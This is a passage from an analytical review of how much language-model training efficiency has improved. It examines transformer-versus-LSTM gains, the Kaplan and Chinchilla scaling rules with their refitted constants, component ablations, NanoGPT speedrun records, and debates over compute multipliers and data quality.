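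Other features of the experiment probably make the transformer look worse than it is. The models read only 128 tokens at a time, far fewer than modern models do. Ho and colleagues point out that tests with more than 1,000 tokens of context may show a larger gain, because transformers seem better suited to long texts. The smallest models are also a poor test of either design. Their vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, each represented by 32 numbers, so the vocabulary table alone takes up 1.6 million parameters, nearly the entire model. This affects the slope less if the fits leave out the smallest runs.

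Sanderson and colleagues cite speech recognition research in which LSTMs were more efficient than transformers at low compute. Gundlach and colleagues found the transformer much more efficient on text at 10¹⁵ FLOP, so the amount of compute at which it becomes more efficient than the LSTM must depend on the task.

The experiment also leaves out LSTM variants from after 2018, the best known of which is xLSTM (2024). In image classification, most of the vision transformer's apparent gain disappeared when researchers compared it with an up-to-date convolutional network instead of one from 2015. A modern recurrent network could similarly shrink the gain in language, particularly if its exponent is closer to the transformer's.

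Whether such a network is a fair baseline depends on the purpose. The best recurrent networks of 2017 are the right comparison for measuring what the transformer added that year. Estimating how much compute the field would need today if nobody had invented the transformer requires a comparison with the networks that researchers would have built instead. Those would presumably have been much better than a one-layer LSTM, since the effort that went into transformers would have gone into something else. The 352× figure is not a very good measure of either quantity, because it compares a transformer at 2023 scale with an LSTM design from before 2017.

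### When the gain grows without new discoveries

If the transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with compute, measured progress can continue for years after the transformer's discovery. The gain rises as developers train larger transformers, even if nobody improves the transformer. On the revised figures, it rose from 77× in 2017 to 352× six years later.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a commentary by the AI research group Forethought, uses the first version's numbers to calculate the effect on the overall rate. Between 2017 and 2025, the total gain over the LSTM was 21,400× with the actual growth in compute, but would have been only 155× if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. These gains correspond to halving times of about seven and 13 months. Most of the smaller gain comes from the transformer, which contributes about 63× at 10¹⁸ FLOP according to the power law above.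 That leaves only 2.5× for everything else in those eight years, a halving time of roughly six years.

The reverse problem arises when the baseline is a recent method. Gundlach and colleagues give an example of zero progress, which assumes that mixture-of-experts models keep a 2× lead over ordinary transformers at every scale. Forethought cites two studies in which the lead grows with compute. It is 7× at 10²² FLOP in one and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. If either study is right, progress measured against an ordinary transformer would be slower than progress measured against an LSTM, but not zero.

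A gain that grows with scale is also harder to spot early. At 10¹⁵ FLOP the transformer looks like an improvement of several times, which careful tuning of the older method could almost match. Forethought argues that the advantage becomes hard to miss as training runs grow, because even a badly built transformer would now beat an LSTM by a wide margin. On this view, if its inventors had not found the transformer in 2017, somebody else probably would have before long, and its gain would have been larger when it appeared.

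### Looking for a break in 2017

Ho and colleagues tested for changes in the pace of progress and found a pronounced break only at the start of 2017, though an innovation that raised efficiency 77×, or even 9.6×, might be expected to change the pace visibly.

The timing of the break doesn't fit the transformer well. The original paper came out in mid-2017, and the earliest decoder-only transformer in the dataset (the type behind the GPT models) dates from 2018. If transformers had caused the break, it should appear at least as clearly with a cutoff at the start of 2018 as with one at the start of 2017, but it does not. A more likely explanation is that the dataset has few early models, so a handful of unusual results could make the rate before 2017 look slow.

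The lack of a break at the other cutoffs is not good evidence against a large effect either, because the test has little statistical power, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. A gain that grows by 63% a year adds about 0.7 doublings of efficiency annually, which is small compared with the uncertainty in their preferred formula. Fitted to the whole period, that formula has a 90% interval of 1.1 to 3.6 doublings a year, and splitting the data at a cutoff leaves even fewer models for estimating each rate. The test is also designed to detect a lasting change in the rate of progress. A single jump of 9.6× is 3.3 doublings, which a formula with only two constant rates would have to spread over several years.

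Ho and colleagues also use the test to argue against the idea that the transformer was a pivotal advance followed by much smaller ones. If that were true, they reason, progress should have slowed after the transformer, but with a 2018 cutoff progress seems to speed up slightly. This argument works only if the transformer's gain was a one-time jump. Training runs grew quickly after 2018, and if the transformer's advantage grew with them, the formula could show steady progress even if later innovations contributed very little.

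## Compute-optimal scaling: a correction worth about two to four times

A lab with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more training data. Training compute is about 6ND, so doubling the number of parameters N halves the number of training tokens D. Between 2020 and 2022, developers of the largest models made them too large for the amount of data they trained on. By most estimates, correcting this saved a factor of two to four in compute, but the figure depends on which constants the analyst uses and on what developers would otherwise have done.

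### The 2020 rule and the 2022 rule

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, for a training compute budget C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27. With ten times as much compute, a lab following this Kaplan rule would make its model 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text.

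Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best split of compute between model size and training data in three ways: by finding the lowest loss at each level of compute along their training curves, by varying model size at fixed compute, and by fitting the loss formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. Optimal model size grew as compute raised to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, respectively. Size and data should therefore grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each for ten times more compute, which keeps the ratio near 20 tokens per parameter.

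The rule is named after Chinchilla, a model trained to test it. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about as much compute as training an earlier model, Gopher, with 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the knowledge test MMLU, against Gopher's 60.0%. Chinchilla also had a different optimizer, a slightly different tokenizer and a different mix of data, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the rule. Nor does it measure a compute-equivalent gain, which would require finding the smallest Chinchilla-style model that matches Gopher.

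### Working out the gain for one budget

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain instead. They assumed that the Chinchilla loss formula is correct, with the constants printed in the 2022 paper:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

They then supposed that a developer splits the budget by the Kaplan rule, which in these units is

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27.

For a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023, this gives a model with 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. With those numbers, the loss formula gives a loss of 2.22.

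The next step is to find the smallest budget that reaches the same loss with the best split. For a given C, the formula has its minimum at

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)),

and the remaining compute pays for data. Substituting this back into the loss formula and solving for compute gives

C′ = 5.4 × 10¹⁹/(L − 1.69)^6.5.

A loss of 2.22 therefore needs only about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the gain C/C′ is 3.7×.

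| | Kaplan rule | Best split |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (FLOP) | 1.3 × 10²² | 3.5 × 10²¹ |
| Parameters | 50 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Tokens | 43 billion | 183 billion |
| Loss due to limited size | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Loss due to limited data | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.69 |

The larger model has far more parameters than it can use with so little text. More than 80% of its loss above the floor comes from the shortage of data.

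### Why the gain grows with scale

At around 10¹⁹ FLOP, both rules give roughly 20 to 30 tokens per parameter. Above that, the best ratio hardly changes, but the Kaplan ratio falls by a factor of 2.9 for every tenfold increase in compute, to about eight tokens per parameter at 10²⁰ FLOP and less than one at 10²².

Small departures from the best ratio of tokens to parameters waste little compute, but large ones waste much more. If 20 tokens per parameter is best, a model with 40 needs only about 4% more compute to reach the same loss, and one with four needs about 26% more. A model with one token per parameter needs 2.2 times as much compute as one with 20.

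At very large budgets, nearly all the avoidable loss comes from the shortage of data, and the gain becomes proportional to about C^0.51, so a hundredfold increase in compute raises it about tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues offer this approximation for budgets above about 10²³ FLOP, but that threshold is too low. At that budget the approximation gives a gain of 3×, while their full formula gives 7×.

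They write that the gain stays below 10× over much of the range of compute in current use. Under the full formula, it passes 10× a little above 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is less than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Their figure for "2023 compute" comes from a trend across notable models and is about a twenty-fourth of what GPT-3 used, so the 3.7× gain applies to a fairly ordinary 2023 model, not one of the largest.

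### Four times or 26 times at PaLM's scale

Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.75× for models the size of GPT-2 and 4× for models the size of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022. They chose PaLM as the upper end because its developers probably trained it before they knew of the new rule, whereas GPT-4's developers probably already knew of it. But at PaLM's training compute of 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the formula from Gundlach and colleagues gives a gain of 26×.

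The two teams probably mean different things by the Kaplan rule. Ho and colleagues minimized a loss function of parameter count and dataset size from Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper. That paper gives such a function for models trained on a limited dataset until they stop improving, and at PaLM's compute budget its minimum is at about two tokens per parameter. Gundlach and colleagues used the paper's separate rule for the most efficient use of compute, which gives 2.3 trillion parameters and 180 billion tokens, or 0.08 tokens per parameter.

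No developer of a leading model trained one so lopsided. GPT-3 was trained on about 1.7 tokens per parameter and PaLM on about 1.4. Ho and colleagues take these ratios as evidence that developers roughly followed the Kaplan rule, but GPT-3 had only about a third of the parameters that the C^0.73 version gives for its compute budget. Kaplan and colleagues had noted that, because of hardware limits, researchers usually train smaller models for longer than is most efficient. They had also warned that their trends contradict each other at large scale and must break down by 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. The 26× figure comes from applying their rule beyond that point.

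### The refitted formula

The constants in the Chinchilla formula also have problems. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of 245 training runs from the position and color of the dots in one of the 2022 paper's charts. They refitted the formula to 240 of the runs, leaving out five with very little data for their size. The exponent for data rose from 0.285 to 0.366, and the floor from 1.69 to 1.82.

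The original paper gave an 80% interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues got an interval about 50 times wider. They calculated that an interval as narrow as the original would take about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. One of the original authors traced the problem to the fitting program, which averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. The resulting values were so small that the program stopped too early, both in the main fit and in every bootstrap refit. The refits barely moved from their starting points, so their estimates were too close together and the interval was too narrow.

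*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes an independent reconstruction from 115 points that puts the exponent at about 0.50. It reproduces the narrow interval by starting every bootstrap refit from the finished main fit, a common shortcut.

The original constants are also inconsistent with the rule they are supposed to support. They imply about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, whereas the refitted ones imply about 20, in line with the other two methods in the 2022 paper. The paper also rounds the data exponent to 0.28 from the 0.2849 in its source files, and Besiroglu and colleagues show that this small difference noticeably worsens the fit.

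Gundlach and colleagues used the rounded values. With the unrounded ones, the gain in the worked example falls from 3.7× to 3.0×, and with the refitted constants it falls to 2.4×. The same calculation works for real models, using their actual parameters and tokens instead of the Kaplan rule:

| Split | Budget (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter | Gain, printed constants | Gain, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
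| Kaplan rule | 10²⁰ | 8 | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| Kaplan rule | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.9 | 3.7× | 2.4× |
| Kaplan rule, GPT-3's budget | 3.2 × 10²³ | 0.2 | 11× | 5.5× |
| Kaplan rule, PaLM's budget | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.08 | 26× | 10.5× |
| GPT-3 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1.7 | 3.0× | 1.6× |
| Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.1 | 3.9× | 2.0× |
| PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 | 3.6× | 1.7× |

For the three real models, the printed constants give 3× to 4×, and the refitted constants give 1.6× to 2×. The refitted constants match the data more closely, so the lower range is the better estimate of what their developers could have saved. The estimate also rises very little between GPT-3 and PaLM, because developers did not keep lowering the ratio as the Kaplan rule prescribes.

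### Where the 2020 error came from

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the discrepancy with Kaplan and colleagues' results came from the latter's learning rate schedule. That schedule was the same however long a model trained, which puts short runs at a disadvantage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still gives a similar explanation, that the discrepancy came from using results from early in training. Two studies from 2024 suggest other causes.

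Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the Kaplan result and then changed one thing at a time. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for model size moved like this:

| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 experiments | 0.835 |
| Also counting the compute of the model's last layer | 0.706 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.602 |
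| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.571 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.497 |

The last layer turns the model's internal state into predictions for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out of the compute count understates compute by about 10% for the larger models in the study, but by about 90% for the smallest. The warm-up, when the learning rate rises from zero at the start of training, lasted so long in the 2020 work that small models needed extra data to complete it. As a result, the best amount of data seemed to grow slowly as models got larger. Lowering the learning rate later in training made little difference, and the final set-up reproduced the Chinchilla exponent without it.

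The table starts above the published 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88 and got 0.73 after correcting for batch size, the amount of text in each training step. Porian and colleagues got 0.717 when they imitated that correction.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the error to how the 2020 study counted parameters. It excluded the embeddings, the vocabulary table that makes up much of a small model. Pearce and Song simulated training runs from the Chinchilla formula, using only the model sizes in the 2020 study and excluding the embeddings. They got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, although the formula's own exponent is about 0.5. Their explanation is less complete because they did not examine the warm-up, but the two studies agree that the error came from small models and shrinks as models get larger.

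An exponent measured on small models was wrong by enough to mislead the developers of models hundreds of times larger. The LSTM comparison carries a similar risk, even though all the compute was counted and the warm-up was scaled to each run.

### Whether correcting a mistake is an innovation

The 2022 paper showed how best to split a compute budget between model size and amount of training text. Training a smaller model on more text required no new technique, but it saved compute, so there is a reasonable case for counting the finding as algorithmic progress. The size of the gain depends on how far the earlier split was from the best one, and a developer who already had it right gains nothing. Compared with the splits used for GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM, the gain is about 2×. Compared with the earlier published rule, the gain grows without limit as the compute budget increases.

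The size of the gain also depends on the period measured. The Kaplan rule dates from 2020, and if researchers before then trained smaller models for longer, they may have been closer to the best split than those who came after. In that case the field lost some efficiency in 2020 and regained it in 2022, and the gain over the whole decade is smaller than the gain since 2020.

In Gundlach and colleagues' accounting, the choice changes how much of the gain is credited to the transformer and how much to the correction. They scale the LSTM optimally but apply the Kaplan rule to the early transformer, so the transformer's 352× leaves out the 3.7× gain from the new rule, which is 16% of their total on a logarithmic scale. If both designs had used the best split of compute from the start, the transformer would be credited with the full 1,300× and the correction with nothing. Keeping their accounting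 but using the refitted constants would make the correction worth 2.4× and the transformer about 550×.

They also use the 3.7× figure to help explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, which is questionable. The formula behind that estimate has separate terms for parameters and data, so when a developer splits the same compute better between the two, the formula should attribute the lower loss to those terms and not to the passage of time. Methods that use only total compute, such as the capability index built from 38 benchmarks, do count a better split as progress.

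### Allocation since 2022

Later research has mostly refined the ratio. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) reports that the best number of bytes of text per parameter stays nearly constant across budgets and tokenizers. The best number of tokens per parameter varies with the tokenizer, because one that packs more text into each token needs fewer tokens. The figure of 20 therefore depends partly on the tokenizer that Hoffmann and colleagues used.

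The best ratio of training tokens to parameters changes little when a developer runs out of new text and has to repeat it. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), the best runs on a fixed amount of text used 16 to 24 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, compared with about 25 for fresh text. Model size and the number of passes through the text both grew roughly as the square root of compute, until extra compute stopped helping.

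The loss formula may also need replacing. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative. In one set of runs, its error on models larger than those in the fit was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's (0.47 against 1.48). But its error was only slightly lower for the farthest extrapolations in that set (2.32 against 2.46), which matter most for estimating gains at large scale.

Many developers now depart from the Chinchilla rule on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but the rule ignores the compute needed to run the model afterward. A smaller model trained on much more text takes less compute to run. By the refitted formula, a model trained on 200 tokens per parameter needs about 1.6 times as much training compute as one with the best split, the same penalty GPT-3 incurred by training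 on too few tokens per parameter. A study that compared only training compute and loss would record this as a drop in efficiency, although the developer may save far more compute over the model's lifetime.

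## Smaller innovations: ablations, data improvements and speed records

Besides the transformer and compute-optimal scaling, language model developers have adopted dozens of smaller changes since 2017. Researchers have tested only some of them separately, and most of those improve efficiency by less than 1.5×. The combined gain from all the changes is hard to estimate because the individual gains overlap, and because the measured gain from the same change can be several times larger in one study than in another.

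### Swapping one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older version. They tried at least three learning rates for each variant, then measured how much more compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all the variants could reach.

| Component | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
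| Activation function | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Position encoding | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44× |
| Normalization | After attention to before it | 1.87× |
| Normalization | LayerNorm to RMSNorm | 1.09× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Older schedules to cosine | under 1.05× |
| Optimizer | SGD to AdamW | 1.67× |
| Optimizer | Adam to AdamW | negligible |

The activation function is a simple nonlinear step inside each layer, and position encoding represents where each token is in the text. Normalization rescales the signals passing through the network, and the optimizer determines how each training step changes the parameters. Only two of the seven changes have a compute-equivalent gain above 1.5×. RMSNorm and newer schedules also make training more stable, a benefit this measure doesn't capture.

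Estimates vary even for a single well-defined component such as rotary encoding, which is either a small gain or one of the largest on the list, depending on the study. Gundlach and colleagues cite an earlier test in which the gain was only 1.1× to 1.3×. Sanderson and colleagues calculated 1.7× from the paper that introduced rotary encoding, then got 1.87× and 1.35× in their own experiments at two model sizes.

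### Why the gains do not multiply

A 2017-style transformer differs from the modern one in its activation function, position encoding, normalization and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains from these changes gives 3.55×, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the modern design was only 1.33× more efficient. In the comparison with the LSTM, the product is also too high, at 21.7× against a measured 7.9×. Nearly all of that gap comes from the same four components, because the product exceeds the measured gain by a factor of about 2.7 in both comparisons.

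Their explanation is that components work best with others of the same generation. A modern car with a Model T engine might run worse than a real Model T, so testing the engine this way would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Similarly, reverting one component of a finished model measures the value of the new component plus the harm from the mismatch. Reverting every component at once avoids the mismatch.

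The measurement method probably also widened the gap. The 1.33× and 7.9× come from curves fitted to many model sizes, whereas the separate gains come from individual training runs. These runs give 2.7× for the modern transformer over the 2017-style one and 5.9× over the LSTM. On that basis, the product of the separate gains for the LSTM comparison would be about 7.8×, only 1.3 times the measured gain. The gains still overlap, but perhaps much less than the headline figures suggest.

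This affects any list of supposedly independent gains. To add up historical progress, Gundlach and colleagues shrink the logarithms of the separate gains by the same factor until the gains multiply to the measured total. The largest gain in the table falls from 1.87× to about 1.15× with a total of 1.33×, but only to 1.63× with the total from individual runs. The size of each gain depends on which other changes the model already has, as in Jordan's CIFAR-10 program.

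### The same changes at two model sizes

Sanderson and colleagues instead added newer components to an older design. They trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each and recorded how soon each variant matched the baseline's final loss.

| Change | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
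| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

Multiplying the gains in the first three rows gives 3.65× and 1.92×, close to the measured combined gains of 3.48× and 1.80×. Gains may overlap less when researchers add parts to an old design than when they remove them from a new one, though only two of these three changes should affect the loss. The exception is FlashAttention, which makes the calculation run faster on a GPU without changing the mechanism, so its 1.06× is probably noise. It did cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes.

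Sanderson and colleagues classify layer normalization and rotary encoding as improvements that work at every scale, but the combined gain roughly halved when the model doubled in size. This may be due more to the short runs than to model size, since they say the full model needs about 600,000 steps to finish learning.

The last two rows are less reliable. In the larger model, sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones, reached a lower loss than the baseline (3.418 against 3.542). By the paper's definition, the gain should be above 1, but the paper reports 0.96×. Multi-query attention has the same inconsistency. The table is therefore weak evidence for the paper's claim that these two methods merely match the baseline in larger models.

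### Mixture-of-experts, tokenizers and data

Gundlach and colleagues did not test three other important kinds of change, because their effects are hard to measure in tiny models. They took the efficiency gains from the literature instead: about 2× for mixture-of-experts, 1.68× for better tokenizers and up to 3× for better data.

Sanderson and colleagues give a much higher range for mixture-of-experts, 7× to 11×. The 11× comes from dividing the 30.8 million GPU-hours that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B by the 2.8 million that DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3. As Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge, the two models also differ in their chips, data and many other methods, so this ratio does not measure the gain from mixture-of-experts alone. The 7× is sounder because it comes from comparing the Switch Transformer with an ordinary model that uses the same compute per token. It is still far above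 the 2× or less in most of the studies that Gundlach and colleagues cite. Two studies cited by Forethought suggest that the gain may grow with scale.

The tokenizer figure is probably too high. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks the 68% penalty comes from an unrealistic case, in which a tokenizer built only from English has to handle many languages. In a comparison he cites, a recent tokenizer compressed text at most 15% better than GPT-2's tokenizer from 2019. The gain was also small in an unofficial speed competition run in January 2025, where a new tokenizer with a much smaller vocabulary cut the training time for a small model from 2.99 to 2.77 minutes, a gain of 1.08×.

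The DCLM dataset's developers claim a tenfold efficiency gain, but most older web datasets in the same study were within a factor of three of one another.

Multiplying the 7.9× gain over the LSTM by 2× for mixture-of-experts, 3× for data and 1.6× for tokenizers gives about 76×. Gundlach and colleagues base their figure of less than 100× in small models on this product. The true total is probably lower than 76×, because their own results show that gains overlap.

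### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is the densest public record of successive gains. It is a competition founded by Keller Jordan, who also wrote the fast CIFAR-10 program. Competitors use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on the FineWeb web-text dataset as fast as possible. The starting point was a 45-minute run from May 2024 that reproduced the smallest version of GPT-2.

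Ecosyste.ms' *NanoGPT (124M) in 3 minutes*, an early-2025 copy of the competition's page, lists the rules. Competitors may change almost anything except the stream of training or test text, but they may not use certain slow compiler settings. They must also submit enough repeated runs to show, at p < 0.01, that the average loss meets the target.

METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, when the time stood at 1.43 minutes. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, continues the list to October 28, 2026, and ends with his own time of 6.7 seconds. Combining this list with the older one gives 92 successive improvements, for a total speedup of about 400×:

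| Size of improvement | June to December 2024 | Since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.01× | 0 | 32 |
| 1.01× to 1.05× | 1 | 37 |
| 1.05× to 1.10× | 6 | 5 |
| 1.10× to 1.50× | 9 | 0 |
| 1.69× | 0 | 1 |
| 5.95× | 0 | 1 |

Until autumn 2026, no record had improved on the previous one by as much as 1.5×, and the median gain since January 2025 was about 1.01×. The time then fell from 67.6 to 39.9 seconds, and then to 6.7 seconds. On a logarithmic scale, the last record accounts for about 30% of the total speedup since 2024, while the 74 smaller records since January 2025 account for about 20%.

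Brunborg got his result by using the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle. These processors build a table from 37 billion tokens of text, showing which tokens tend to follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On passages that occur only a few times in those 37 billion tokens, from sources such as *Moby-Dick*, the hints reduce the loss from 3.4–4.6 to 0.03–0.19. Most of the total gain, though, comes from stock phrases.

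The speedup is valid under the competition's rules, but it is not clearly a sixfold gain in the sense used for other innovations. The table uses far more text than the model could process in a few seconds, and much of the extra computation runs on processors that a count of the model's training operations would exclude.

### How well speed records measure innovations

A speed record may contain one idea, several ideas or part of one. The 1.69× record combined at least six changes, including a new optimizer, lower-precision arithmetic and a shallower network. If they contributed equally, each was worth about 1.09×. In contrast, the gains from Muon, an optimizer later used in large models such as Kimi K2, were spread over three records. The record that introduced Muon was a gain of 1.26×, and two later records that improved it added gains of 1.12× and 1.16×. A researcher could count these as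 one innovation worth 1.6× or as three smaller ones.

An idea's importance is also a poor guide to its speedup. METR sorted the records by originality, with help from an AI model, and attributed about 21× of the 31× speedup up to March 2026 to shallow or moderate contributions. One record, a gain of 1.43×, came mainly from switching to a newly released software library for attention. Muon, which METR classes as a breakthrough, produced a smaller gain in its first record. METR also notes that the list omits failed ideas, so it can't be used to estimate how often attempts succeed.

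Some of the changes only suit this target. One record came from ruling out impossible token sequences during the final test, and another from adjusting a setting to match FineWeb's documents. Jordan agrees that some methods are unlikely to work in larger models. In October 2024 he scaled the program up to 1.5 billion parameters, about 12 times the competition's size, and matched the larger GPT-2 on the HellaSwag test for $233 instead of $576. That is a gain of 2.5×, compared with 3.4× to 3.8× for the small model at about the same date, so most but not all of the improvement carried over.

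### A rate of 1.6× a year

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach uses the speedrun to estimate that efficiency improved by about 1.6× a year, with the training data held fixed. Within the competition itself, efficiency improved by more than 6× a year up to March 2026. Gundlach's figure is lower because he spreads a gain of roughly 30× over the seven years since GPT-2's release in 2019. He assumes that, apart from data, the 2024 starting program was no more efficient than OpenAI's original methods; if it was more efficient, the true rate was higher.

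He also estimated the number of training operations each record used, and found that it fell almost as fast as the training time. Running the same operations faster contributed only about 1.1×. The starting program already used well-optimized software, so such savings may have been larger before 2024.

The rate is close to the 1.58× a year that he derives from his group's experiments for models trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP between 2012 and 2023. He calls the match suspiciously close. The estimates differ more over 2019 to 2023, the years they both cover, when the experiments imply a total gain of 2.85× and the speedrun implies 6.8×.

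Gundlach made his estimate before the two large records of autumn 2026. Those two of the 92 improvements raised the total speedup from about 40× to about 400×, and the average rate over the same seven years from 1.7× to 2.4× a year. These rates are for training time, and the number of operations may not have fallen as much. Progress had also been uneven before then. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes for the first half of 2025.

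### Amodei's description of gains inside laboratories

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that every leading AI company regularly finds many efficiency gains, or "compute multipliers". Most are about 1.2×, some are about 2× and an occasional one is about 10×. He guessed that the overall rate of improvement was about 4× a year.

The 4× annual rate is hard to reconcile with the description if the gains multiply. Eight improvements of 1.2×, or two of 2×, would be enough to produce it. A company that found ten improvements of 1.2× and two of 2× in a year would gain 25×, before counting any of 10×. So either "many" means only a handful, or the gains overlap heavily, as the ablations suggest they might.

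Byrnes thinks the 4× rate is far too high for improvements to the training method itself. Seven years at that rate would give a gain of about 16,000×, and he reads Amodei as implying at least 3,000×. Byrnes's own estimate is less than 10× since 2018, excluding the transformer and compute-optimal scaling. He multiplies about 3× for mixture-of-experts, 1.5× for the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested and 2× for everything they left out. Byrnes has never trained a language model, and he had put the total at 3× to 5× until commenters on his post pointed out methods he had missed. One commenter listed more than a dozen methods in recent Chinese models alone.

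His main objection is that some of Amodei's multipliers may count the same progress twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, then buys more chips, and the larger cluster runs at only 40%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. They might record a gain of 1.5×, but the company is only using its new chips as well as it used the old ones. Anyone who multiplies that gain by the growth in computing power counts part of the growth twice. The same happens when engineers adapt a training method to a new chip's faster, less precise arithmetic, if the hardware figures already include the chip's higher speed.

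Amodei's wording partly supports this objection. He includes better ways of running a model on the same hardware, and illustrates the multipliers with dollar costs. He also cites Hernandez and Brown's rate of 1.68× a year and says it leaves out "efficiency and hardware", which suggests his 4× may include them. A commenter on Byrnes's post collected figures showing large training runs used between 30% and 55% of their chips' peak speed from 2019 to 2025, with no steady rise. Engineers must have made many improvements just to keep that share from falling as clusters grew.

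None of this rules out the 10× multipliers. Byrnes is guessing at what Amodei counted and lacks Amodei's private data. Some commenters also point out that Amodei gave 4× as the current rate, not the average over seven years. But Amodei named no examples and did not say at what scale the companies measured the gains, so his description is weak evidence about the size of individual innovations.

### Is most of the progress in the data?

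The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really data progress. In Byrnes's summary, the improvements include text written by paid experts, synthetic text from stronger models and better filtering. The most direct evidence for this view is Patel and Han's finding that datasets produced larger gains than recipes.

Better data may explain much of the fall in the cost of matching GPT-2. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019 and that his own program can now train a model that does better on a set of 22 tests for about $73. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold saving consists of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better training methods, 2.5× from faster software and 8× from better data. By his split, data accounts for a little under half of the non-hardware gain on a logarithmic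 scale.

Gundlach replies that how developers use data matters as much as its quality. Karpathy estimates that GPT-2 processed 100 billion tokens during training, and he matched its largest version on HellaSwag with fewer than 30 billion and its smallest with fewer than 10 billion. The apparent gain is 3× to 10×, but OpenAI had trained on the same text many times over, and probably with a poor balance between model size and data. Gundlach thinks better text, in the same quantity, would account for only 2× to 4×. He also suspects that Karpathy's educational web pages happen to suit HellaSwag, and is more sympathetic to Millidge's view for specialized benchmarks.

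Much of the disagreement is probably due to studies using different measures. New training text helps models less with predicting a fixed collection of Wikipedia articles than with answering exam questions, so studies that measure loss should find smaller gains from data than studies that use benchmarks.

Data improvements are also hard to separate from algorithmic ones. One of Byrnes's commenters argues that synthetic text should count as an algorithmic improvement, because a better algorithm produced it. Another points out that Gopher, from 2021, needed about a tenth of the compute that two 2023 model families used to reach the same HellaSwag scores, and that nothing in its published method explains this. Byrnes suspects that the data is the reason, since Gopher's developer had about 20 times as much text from books. A study of published methods could not attribute the tenfold difference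 to any innovation.

### Optimizer gains and well-tuned baselines

The vision transformer's measured gain shrank against a better baseline, and the same has happened with optimizers. Researchers long thought that SGD was much worse than Adam for training transformers. As Gundlach and colleagues note, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto found in 2025 that the gap becomes very small with the right settings. Gundlach and colleagues used the settings recommended in that study and still measured a gain of 1.67× for AdamW. They also found it nearly impossible to scale up SGD training with batches of more than 128 text samples, so AdamW's advantage may be greater in large training runs, which use far bigger batches.

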